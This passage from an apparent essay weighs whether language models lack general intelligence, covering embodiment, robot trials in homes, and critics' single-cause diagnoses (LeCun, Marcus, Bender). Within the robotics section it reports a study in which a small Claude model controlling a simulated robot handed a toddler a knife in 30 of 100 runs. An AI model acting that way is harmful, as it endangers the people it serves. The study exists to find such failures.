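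The line also moves as developers build more into their models. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up inside the services that companies sell, and cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which grew out of an internal harness. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) uses a harness to produce training material for a model that later runs without it. The rule may therefore exclude a piece of software this year and count the same ability next year. This is right, because the later system can do by itself what the earlier one needed people for.

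People also depend on aids that others design, such as checklists for surgeons and manuals for new employees. But a manual serves everyone who does the job, and a capable person can find and follow one unaided. The rule excludes help that is more like having an expert rearrange every new task around the worker. We would doubt the general competence of anyone who always needed such help.

The rule matters most for lasting memory, because it is the only ability that disappears completely when evaluators test the weights alone. If we count the notes, models can recall past sessions and facts. A critic who still gives them a zero for memory would also have to give Otto a zero for everything in his notebook. That scoring is reasonable for a memory test but not for deciding whether Otto is intelligent.

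## No physical competence

A harness can connect a language model to a robot as easily as to a search engine, so critics can't settle the question of physical competence just by pointing out that models have no bodies. They also have to say what a general intelligence needs a body for. Three claims tend to run together here:

1. A general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world.
2. It must understand the physical world.
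3. It must have learned through a body.

They can come apart. A paralyzed engineer understands machines she can't touch, while a bricklaying machine acts all day and understands nothing.

### Acting in the physical world

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. To explain this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, he argued that our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and a very short time on abstract reasoning, so the older skills feel effortless even though they are harder to reproduce. A critic can argue from this that physical skill takes a great deal of intelligence, which we overlook because we aren't aware of using it.

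Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a coffee test that fits this argument. A robot must enter an ordinary, unfamiliar house, find the coffee, the machine, the water and a mug, work out which buttons to press, and brew a cup. Most adults could do this, including many who would fail a calculus exam. In July 2026 Yann LeCun similarly complained that no robot matches a ten-year-old or a house cat. He was replying to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning professor at New York University, who had taken the opposing side.

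LeCun's comparison with cats is weak support for the view that general intelligence requires physical skill. Cats have superb balance and reflexes but aren't thought to have general intelligence of the human kind. Stephen Hawking had very little physical skill for most of his life, and nobody doubted his intelligence. The comparison is better evidence that AI systems lack something else, which LeCun thinks is an internal model of how the world works.

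Difficulty is also a poor guide to what counts as intelligence, since digestion is hard to engineer too and we don't count it as intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, point out that we wouldn't call someone intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle, because we treat such skills as standard for our species.

The original use of "artificial general intelligence" gives critics a little more support, though it doesn't clearly require physical ability. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems usable in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Many operations involve moving things, but an officer who directs one by radio is also using human intelligence.

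### Learning through a body

The best-known argument that a mind must learn through a body concerns meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He concluded that some words must get their meaning from our ability to use our senses to pick out the things they name, and that other words can build on those. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

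This is a serious objection to a model trained only on text. But leading models now train on images too, which gives them at least part of the connection Harnad wanted. Language also carries information about the senses. In 1978 Gloria Marmor found that people blind from birth judged the similarity of color words much as sighted people did, because they had learned from other people's talk how the colors relate. Harnad's defenders can reply that blind people already had words grounded in touch and hearing, so language only had to extend their understanding.

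An experiment on kittens suggests that moving matters as well as sensing. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when one kitten walked around a patterned enclosure and its movements carried the other along in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but afterwards only the kitten that had walked put out its paws when it approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had ridden lacked the ability to guide their movements by sight, so the experiment shows that animals need active movement to learn physical skills but leaves open whether anyone needs it to learn to reason.

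Pothos and Widdows argue that language, together with embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, produced humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They think chatbots currently lack only embodiment and, apparently, awareness. Their account may explain well how people came to write symphonies, but embodiment looks weaker as a requirement since November, when a model with no body helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model shares the credit with a human, Levent Alpoge.

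### What the definitions require

The main definitions of AGI differ in how they treat the body. In "Levels of AGI," Morris and colleagues don't require physical skill, noting that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks depend on. If so, embodiment would matter for reaching AGI, even though the definition doesn't require it.

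*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and his co-authors want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors." That reason is sensible, but they apply it inconsistently. Their tests cover how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer and how natural its synthesized voice sounds, though a voice is a kind of actuator. They also test physical understanding. The commonsense questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and one of the visual tests is to notice that a short video shows something implausible.

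Burnell and colleagues come closest to requiring physical action. They list motor movements among the outputs of the faculty they call generation, alongside speech, text and control of a computer, because a system needs outputs to communicate and to complete tasks. They treat motor control, whether of a body or of robotic actuators, as execution, and assign the choice of what to attempt to reasoning and planning. They don't think a system needs every sense to behave intelligently. Touch, smell and temperature sensing would help a robot to cook, they say, but nobody knows how much these senses matter for intelligence, so the first version of their scheme doesn't cover them in detail.

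Under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, how much lacking a body lowers a system's score depends on how evaluators combine the results. If they average the abilities within a faculty, fluent writing and speech can make up for having no limbs. But Burnell and colleagues also say that a generally intelligent system should be expected to show each of the abilities they list, which, taken literally, would rule out a person who can't move.

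### A person who can only blink

In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, able to move little more than his left eyelid. He then wrote a book by blinking to choose letters as an assistant recited the alphabet. He couldn't have made coffee, but the book clearly shows that he was still generally intelligent, so general intelligence doesn't require physical competence.

Bauby could still have taken a version of the coffee test. A helper could have carried a camera into an unfamiliar kitchen and done exactly what he spelled out, even when the instructions were silly. Bauby would have had to guess which cupboard held the coffee and notice if the machine had no water in it. This version requires the same understanding as Wozniak's test, but not the use of hands. We could also give it to a language model and compare the model fairly with people, because both would have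 the same helper.

Chen and colleagues use Hawking's case in much the same way. Johnson reports that they also mention an ability people lack, the octopus's independent control of its eight arms. We don't think lacking this ability makes us any less intelligent.

But the comparison between a paralyzed person and a language model is limited. Hawking had spent two decades walking, falling over and picking things up before doctors diagnosed his disease, and he could still see, hear and feel after it paralyzed him. Bauby was 43 when he had his stroke. Their cases show that general intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop in a system that never had a body.

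Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles from early in life, and many children who have it never walk. In 2002 Arpad von Gontard and colleagues tested children and teenagers with the disease and found that their intelligence was normal on average. So a mind can develop well in a body that moves very little. These children still had all their senses, though, and adults who brought things to them. Nobody has grown up with no senses, so there is no human evidence on whether a mind could develop that way.

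### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Developers turn language models into robot controllers in two ways. They can take a model that handles both images and text and train it on recordings of robots to produce movements, and the result is called a vision-language-action model. Or they can have a general model such as GPT-6 Astra command the robot without any robot training.

The clearest success rates in unfamiliar homes come from a system that was developed in neither of these ways. In September, Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, rented 30 houses and apartments near San Francisco and had robots running its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels there. The robots had practiced these chores elsewhere, but never in those homes or with those objects. The grading was strict, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot had to put away all 13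 to 15 toys in a living room, partly finished work earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

Figure had pretrained the model on Index, its large collection of recordings of human behavior. The same design without this pretraining succeeded only 9% of the time. According to 腾讯科技, Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, had started from a model trained on images and text. The 56% is therefore evidence about robots and hardly any about language models. Figure also ran the test itself, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the field deny that the model generalizes at all.

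Models actually derived from language models have done well on physical tasks mostly after training on the exact task. *LM-X* (2026) compares three vision-language-action models on seven real-robot tasks, after training each model on every task.

| System | Derived from a language model? | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 | No | Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Helix 2.5 without Index | No | The same | 9% |
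| LM-X | Yes | Seven tasks it had trained on | 73.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Yes | The same | 50.7% |
| π0.5 | Yes | The same | 36.4% |

The rows for Helix can't be compared with the others, because the chores were longer and the homes were new to the robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalization a bigger challenge for robotics than agility or dexterity. Generalization here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects.

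Parts of the coffee test are still hard even in simulation. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) gives the results of a re-test of one control system by the maintainers of RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The system moved things from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts, but it set up a mug for coffee in only 5 of 30, switched on an electric kettle in 7 of 30, and never fetched the toast.

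Workplaces are easier to control than homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding. The pilot showed endurance, but the robot did one job in one place, behind extra safety barriers.

### Astra at the controls

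General models with no robot training have become surprisingly good at directing robots. *VICTR* (2026) describes a pilot in which Astra controlled two robot arms. It received an instruction, live pictures from three cameras and the positions of the arms, then planned one to three seconds of movement, looked again and planned the next stretch. It always identified the right objects and what each was for, and it understood how the arms moved although it had never trained on that robot. It was weaker at physical execution, where specialized robot models still did better.

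Other studies support this division between knowing what to do and doing it precisely. According to *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), an evaluation of Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark found that it was strong at understanding what a scene means but limited in precise control. That evaluation, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), also notes that general models' reliability still varies from task to task. As with games, the software around the model matters. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude models' performance on robotics tasks depended strongly on how researchers connected the model to the robot.

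One solution is to give the model ready-made movements. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a humanoid that could already walk to a place, pick things up, put them down and open drawers. Astra first explored a kitchen it had never seen and built a simulated copy of it. When a person asked for their medicine, which was out of sight, Astra worked out from its stored pictures which drawer to try, and the robot fetched the medicine. This is quite close to the coffee test with Bauby's helper, except that the helper is a robot. Astra deserves credit for finding the drawer, but opening it relied mostly on skills that people had built for the robot.

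### Understanding what will happen

Few people would call a system generally intelligent if it didn't know that an unsupported cup falls, so it is reasonable to require a general intelligence to understand the physical world. The evidence on whether language models meet this requirement depends on how we test them.

Models do well in text. Even GPT-4, from 2023, got full marks for commonsense in *A Definition of AGI*. Models did much worse on IntPhys 2, a video test that Meta researchers released in 2025. It shows short clips in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing. People got nearly all of them right, while most of the models did about as well as guessing. Those models are more than a year older than Astra, but even in November 2026, most of the leading models' errors on questions that people find easy came from misreading pictures.

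Language models make more errors when they control a body than when they respond in writing. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both as written descriptions and as the controller of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often the models would fail in real homes.

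Haiku behaves well when the situation is written down, so it probably knows that knives are dangerous to toddlers but fails to connect that knowledge with what the robot's camera shows or what its actions will do. This is still a failure of physical understanding, though a narrower one than knowing nothing about the physical world.

### Is the gap closing?

The gap is closing, and fastest in work that resembles what language models already do. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, couldn't connect to a robot dog. By June 2026 Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed. The team members were not robotics experts, and connecting and programming a robot is largely software work. Ilie and colleagues say language models are still far from solving robotics.

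Predictions about household robots have also tended to be too optimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a Wall Street analyst who predicted in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected one in every Korean household by 2020. A humanoid in Wuhan recently served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment rather than a stranger's kitchen. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that the first 100 robots of its kind are in household testing.

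The largest limit is probably data. The internet supplies enormous amounts of text and pictures, but recordings of robots at work are expensive and cover few situations. Progress in language models doesn't remove this limit. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that a better language model doesn't usually make a better robot, because small, older models are already good enough at the jobs robot makers give them, such as parsing commands and identifying objects. Figure is recording people to get more data, and according to 腾讯科技, Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or nearly six years of experience a day.

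Slow control is another limit. The low-level part of Figure's original Helix model updated the robot's movements 200 times a second. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra committed to one to three seconds of movement at a time, which is long enough to drop a cup. A controller like Helix's would make 200 to 600 corrections in that time.

The robots' bodies seem to be less of a limit, at least for ordinary chores. Salvador reports that 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, lets owners schedule a human expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This suggests that the hardware can do those tasks.

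### Applying the six tests to each claim

| Test | It must act physically | It must understand the physical world | It must have learned through a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No | Yes, to a modest degree | Only if how a system learned matters |
| Human parity | Excludes Bauby | Excludes hardly anyone | Excludes nobody |
| Reach | All physical work, little else | Planning and advice as well as physical work | Unclear |
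| Competence | Execution is weak; choice of action is often good | Good in text, weaker in pictures and with a robot | Not an ability |
| Repair | More data and faster controllers help | More training on images and video should help | Existing models can't change their past |
| Stability | Weak for decades, now improving | Improving | Permanent for existing models |

Lack of physical skill seriously limits a language model's usefulness, but it doesn't rule the model out of general intelligence. The requirement for physical competence fails both the necessity and parity tests, so the conclusion holds however long robots remain clumsy.

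A complete lack of physical understanding would be much closer to a reason in principle to rule a language model out of general intelligence. Current models have some physical understanding. Their errors with pictures and robots are a narrow shortfall, though one that would matter a good deal if a small model were supervising a toddler.

The requirement to have learned through a body is harder to judge, because no human being can serve as a counterexample. But every intelligent person has also had a mother, and nobody thinks general intelligence requires one. Defenders of the requirement need a further reason, usually that a system without a body won't grasp what its words refer to. If this means that the system will make mistakes in practice, Astra is evidence against the claim, because it identified every object it needed and understood the movements of arms it had never trained on. If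 it means that something would be missing even if the system made no mistakes, the claim, like Feser's objection, doesn't depend on any deficit that a test could find.

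## The claim that the deficits share one cause

Many critics think the deficits share one cause, which is that models lack some faculty people have. On this view, a model invents a birthday, forgets an order and misreads a picture for the same underlying reason. Developers seem able to reduce each deficit with more training or better software, but if a faculty is missing, these repairs only hide the symptoms.

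A few failures could also be evidence of a missing faculty. If a student gets 98 sums right and writes nonsense for the other two, we may wonder whether she copied the 98. But only mistakes that someone with the faculty would rarely make are good evidence, because people who understand arithmetic also make ordinary slips.

The argument that the deficits share one cause predates ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* describes an exchange in which Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Gary Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away, since the newer models mainly had more data about how people use words.

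One can coherently reply that every repaired error was only a symptom of a shared cause, but then no repair could be evidence against that cause. To be useful, the claim of a shared cause has to predict which failures will last.

### LeCun: no model of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions would change. LeCun's (2022) position paper makes the world model the basis for reasoning and planning. He argues that language models can't acquire one because text carries too little information about the world. Browning and LeCun's *AI and the limits of language* concludes that a system trained on words alone will never reach a human level of understanding.

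He supports this with arithmetic reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes by sight alone.

LeCun's comparison is weak because bytes measure how much data a channel can carry, not how much a child learns from it. A child staring at the ceiling still receives 2 megabytes a second. Children born blind receive no visual data and still become generally intelligent. LeCun could answer that they learn about the world through touch and hearing, but then the 115 terabytes of visual data aren't necessary for general intelligence. Leading models now also train on images, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them.

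Another of LeCun's arguments is stronger. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. If he is right, progress should be rapid on symbolic work and slow on physical work, however large the models get.

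LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, which reportedly has $1 billion in initial funding (Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he has a commercial interest in being right. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports a new study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in which a small model trained on good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That gives some support to his claim that size can't replace the right data. But the language model still formed a picture of the world, and the comparison doesn't show that a poor one causes the other deficits.

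### Marcus: no rules that hold for every case

Marcus's diagnosis concerns abstraction. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 become 1010 and 0110 become 0110 will copy 1111 as 1111. The networks tended to end their answers in 0 because every training example did.

People seem to learn rules with variables, such as "for any x, the answer is x". Such rules cover cases unlike any they have seen. Marcus calls these rules universals, and he thinks a system needs explicit symbols to represent them. In a 2025 passage that floorsweepings (2025) reposted, he wrote that a team at Arizona State University had found the same weakness in the latest models, and that the failing "is principled".

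He treats other deficits as consequences. In *How to Rethink A.I*, a September 2025 op-ed in The New York Times, he wrote that models sometimes botch answers because they don't fully understand the concepts they meet. His remedy, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2025), is "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on logic, algebra and programming. If his diagnosis is right, models will keep failing on cases unlike their training data, and more data won't help much.

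A small experiment gives the remedy some support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 32% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. But the best language models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2, so explicit symbols seem to save computing but not to be necessary for solving the puzzles.

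### Bender and Hanna: text without understanding

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and deny that there is anything in a language model to repair. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes chatbots as programs proficient only at predicting words from other words, and calls AGI a vague term that helps companies avoid accountability.

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had set out the argument behind this in 2020. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't help. Bender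 and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) report a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing. 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer split the dispute into three questions. Is it a category error to talk about understanding in such systems? Do the systems build something like human concepts, meaning mental models that include causes? If they don't, could their enormous store of statistical correlations serve the same purpose?

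The question about category error is the only one that experiments can't answer. If "without understanding" means that nothing a model did could count as understanding, the diagnosis predicts no failures, and the deficits aren't evidence for it. If it means that models will fail where words have to connect with things, as the octopus did with the bear, it makes a prediction that holds only in part for current models. Astra picked out the right objects through a robot's cameras and knew what they were for, but leading models still misread pictures that people find easy.

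Mathematics is a poor test of this diagnosis. A proof checker verifies a proof by its form alone, without understanding it, so Bender and Hanna could accept the Riemann proof and argue that mathematics is a special case where form is enough.

### Which deficits eased together

If one missing faculty caused all the deficits, they should persist together and ease together. They haven't.

| Deficit | Change from 2025 to late 2026 | Suspected cause of its own |
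|---|---|---|
| Failure on unfamiliar problems | Very fast in the leading models | Harnesses that discarded the model's reasoning |
| Loss of coherence | Fast where a computer can check the work, less clear elsewhere | Few rewards in training for work that is hard to check |
| Failure on altered tasks | Fast, though errors with pictures remain | No time to reason before answering |
| False statements | Large gains in some models, few in others | Tests that reward guessing |
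| No lasting memory | Little, apart from better use of notes | Weights that developers keep fixed |
| No physical competence | Fast at choosing what to do, slow at doing it | Few recordings of robots, slow control |

Memory is the deficit that fits a common cause worst. Even a system with an excellent world model or explicit symbols would forget everything between sessions if its developers froze its weights and stored no notes. Each diagnosis also explains some deficits much better than others. LeCun's explains little about invented facts, since years of watching the world wouldn't teach a model Adam Kalai's birthday. Marcus's explains them better, since a system with an explicit list of facts could check its sentences against the list. But it explains physical skill poorly, since hardly anyone thinks a person needs symbols to catch a cup.

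Still, the unevenness is close to the pattern LeCun predicted in Seoul, with code and mathematics advancing faster than physical work. Marcus likewise suspected that Astra would do best in "verifiable domains". But a rival explanation is that developers can train models intensively on anything a computer can check.

The two explanations predict different results on work that uses only words but has no checkable answer. A lack of physical knowledge shouldn't make a model bad at judging philosophical arguments, yet METR found models worse than people at that. One result is weak evidence, but it favors the explanation based on training.

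### Astra's rules and Marcus's vindication

The ARC-AGI-3 games are a good test of what happens when a language model gains an ability that critics said it lacked. Astra wrote down the rules and state of each game in its own shorthand. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. P is a variable in the sense Marcus cares about, because it can stand for any position, including ones Astra has not yet visited.

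Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". Astra's success does support his claim that reliable reasoning needs symbolic models. But unless OpenAI built in something new, it also counts against his claim that networks trained as language models won't acquire such models without added machinery.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out, and Marcus complained that we know little about how the system works. But ARC Prize had seen similar notes from earlier models, which suggests the difference is one of degree.

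A defender of Marcus could say that a network with written notes is already a neurosymbolic system, because the notes supply the symbols, much as a person doing algebra on paper needs both a brain and written symbols. That seems a fair description, but it also covers every language model that writes out its reasoning, so the need for a neurosymbolic system can't be a reason to exclude language models from general intelligence.

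When a model gains an ability that critics said such models couldn't have, the critics can withdraw the claim, say that the new model is a different kind of system, or say that the ability isn't real. Saying that it is a different kind of system requires evidence about how it works, and saying that the ability isn't real requires a test that can distinguish a real ability from a fake one.

Marcus's main reservation suggests such a test. He called the robustness of Astra's ability "THE key question", and the games can't answer it because everything in them follows fixed rules. Researchers could test whether Astra still writes accurate rules when outcomes are partly random, or when the rules change without warning. They could also insert a false rule into its notes. If Astra kept playing well without noticing, its success would come from something other than the notes. Marcus would then need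 to say how much robustness is enough, since people's grasp of rules is imperfect too.

Astra's success is less of a problem for LeCun's view, because a small grid with fixed rules is the sort of predictable world in which he expects language models to do well.

### Does it matter how the system does it?

Functionalists hold that a thing is intelligent because of what it can do, whatever it's made of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, applied this view to the models of 2023 and argued that they were already general in the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they could handle, the languages they knew, and their ability to learn a new task from a prompt. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer although it was slow and unreliable. They accepted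 that the models had flaws, but argued that fixing all of them, including those people share, would mean building a superintelligence.

They sort criticisms into two kinds. Under a prescriptive criticism, a system must pass a test and also work in a certain way to count as AGI. They reject these criticisms, arguing that a critic who thinks passing the test isn't enough should improve the test. An empirical criticism is a claim that a certain approach won't work, and a system that passes a well-constructed test "automatically defeats" it. They also deny that neural networks lack symbols, since networks can learn symbolic representations in training. Astra's notes seem to support them on this point.

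Agüera y Arcas also proposes a common cause, but for language models' strengths. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. People with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or compose music, but he sees no such clean separation in language models. Even if he is right that their general ability came from one source, their remaining weaknesses could have many causes.

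Critics answer that very different processes can produce the same behavior, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as a long-standing result of cognitive psychology. They also cite medical models that stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a model gives the right diagnosis without the information a doctor would need, it is presumably not reasoning as the doctor does. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the limits of current systems "central rather than peripheral".

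Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which the language model BERT came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can correctly say that the test was badly made, but the researchers discovered this by examining how BERT got its answers. So we sometimes need to know about the process to tell whether a test is any good. The functionalists are right that a difference in process matters to a system's tier only if it affects behavior somewhere, but as their critics rightly point out, it often affects behavior outside the test.

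Some critics deny that behavior would ever be enough. Salvaggio would say that a model that passes the bar exam only behaves as if it knows the law. He makes an exception for code, where a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to tell from one that can. It isn't clear why the exception shouldn't extend to mathematics or a game with unknown rules.

### What would separate one cause from many

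The claim of a common cause is testable if we state it carefully. Suppose the size of deficit i in some model is

dᵢ = aᵢ × c + eᵢ

where c is how badly the model lacks the missing faculty, aᵢ is how strongly that lack feeds deficit i, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to that deficit. If a developer reduces c by some amount, each deficit should shrink by aᵢ times that amount. The ratios between the improvements should then be the same whatever the developer did to reduce c. If each repair helps one deficit and leaves the others alone, c is either small or doesn't exist.

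Stronger models could do better on everything even if the deficits had no shared cause, because developers with more computing and staff work on all the deficits at once. The best evidence would come from changing only the suspected cause and checking whether several deficits shrink. LeCun's diagnosis would be much better supported if AMI trained a system on video until it predicted the physical world well, and the system then also stopped inventing references without any training on facts. Adding explicit symbols to a language model would test Marcus's diagnosis in the same way.

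Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. The two abilities then probably depend on different parts of the brain. There are hints of a double dissociation in language models. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, but it scored well below Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard test of unfamiliar games. An earlier version of Fable usually guessed when it didn't know. The evidence is thin, because it combines two releases of Fable, and the gap in game scores almost disappears with a harness that keeps the models' hidden reasoning.

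Researchers could also look inside a model for a single fault that is active whether the model is inventing a fact, losing a goal or misreading a picture. Mitchell and Krakauer thought in 2023 that existing methods from cognitive science weren't adequate for questions like this and called for new ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell still thinks the uneven failures "arguably" come from intrinsic limits of language models, and that any world models they have are unlike ours. She quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models generalize dramatically worse than people and called this "a very fundamental thing".

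Poor generalization is the most plausible shared cause, because it could explain failures on altered tasks, unfamiliar problems and open-ended work alike. But models have recently improved most in those areas, at least where a computer can check the result. Memory and physical control have improved least, and both deficits have explanations that don't involve a missing faculty. On present evidence, several causes explain the deficits better than one, so a critic who treats a made-up birthday or a clumsy robot as a sign of a deeper deficit needs to show the connection.
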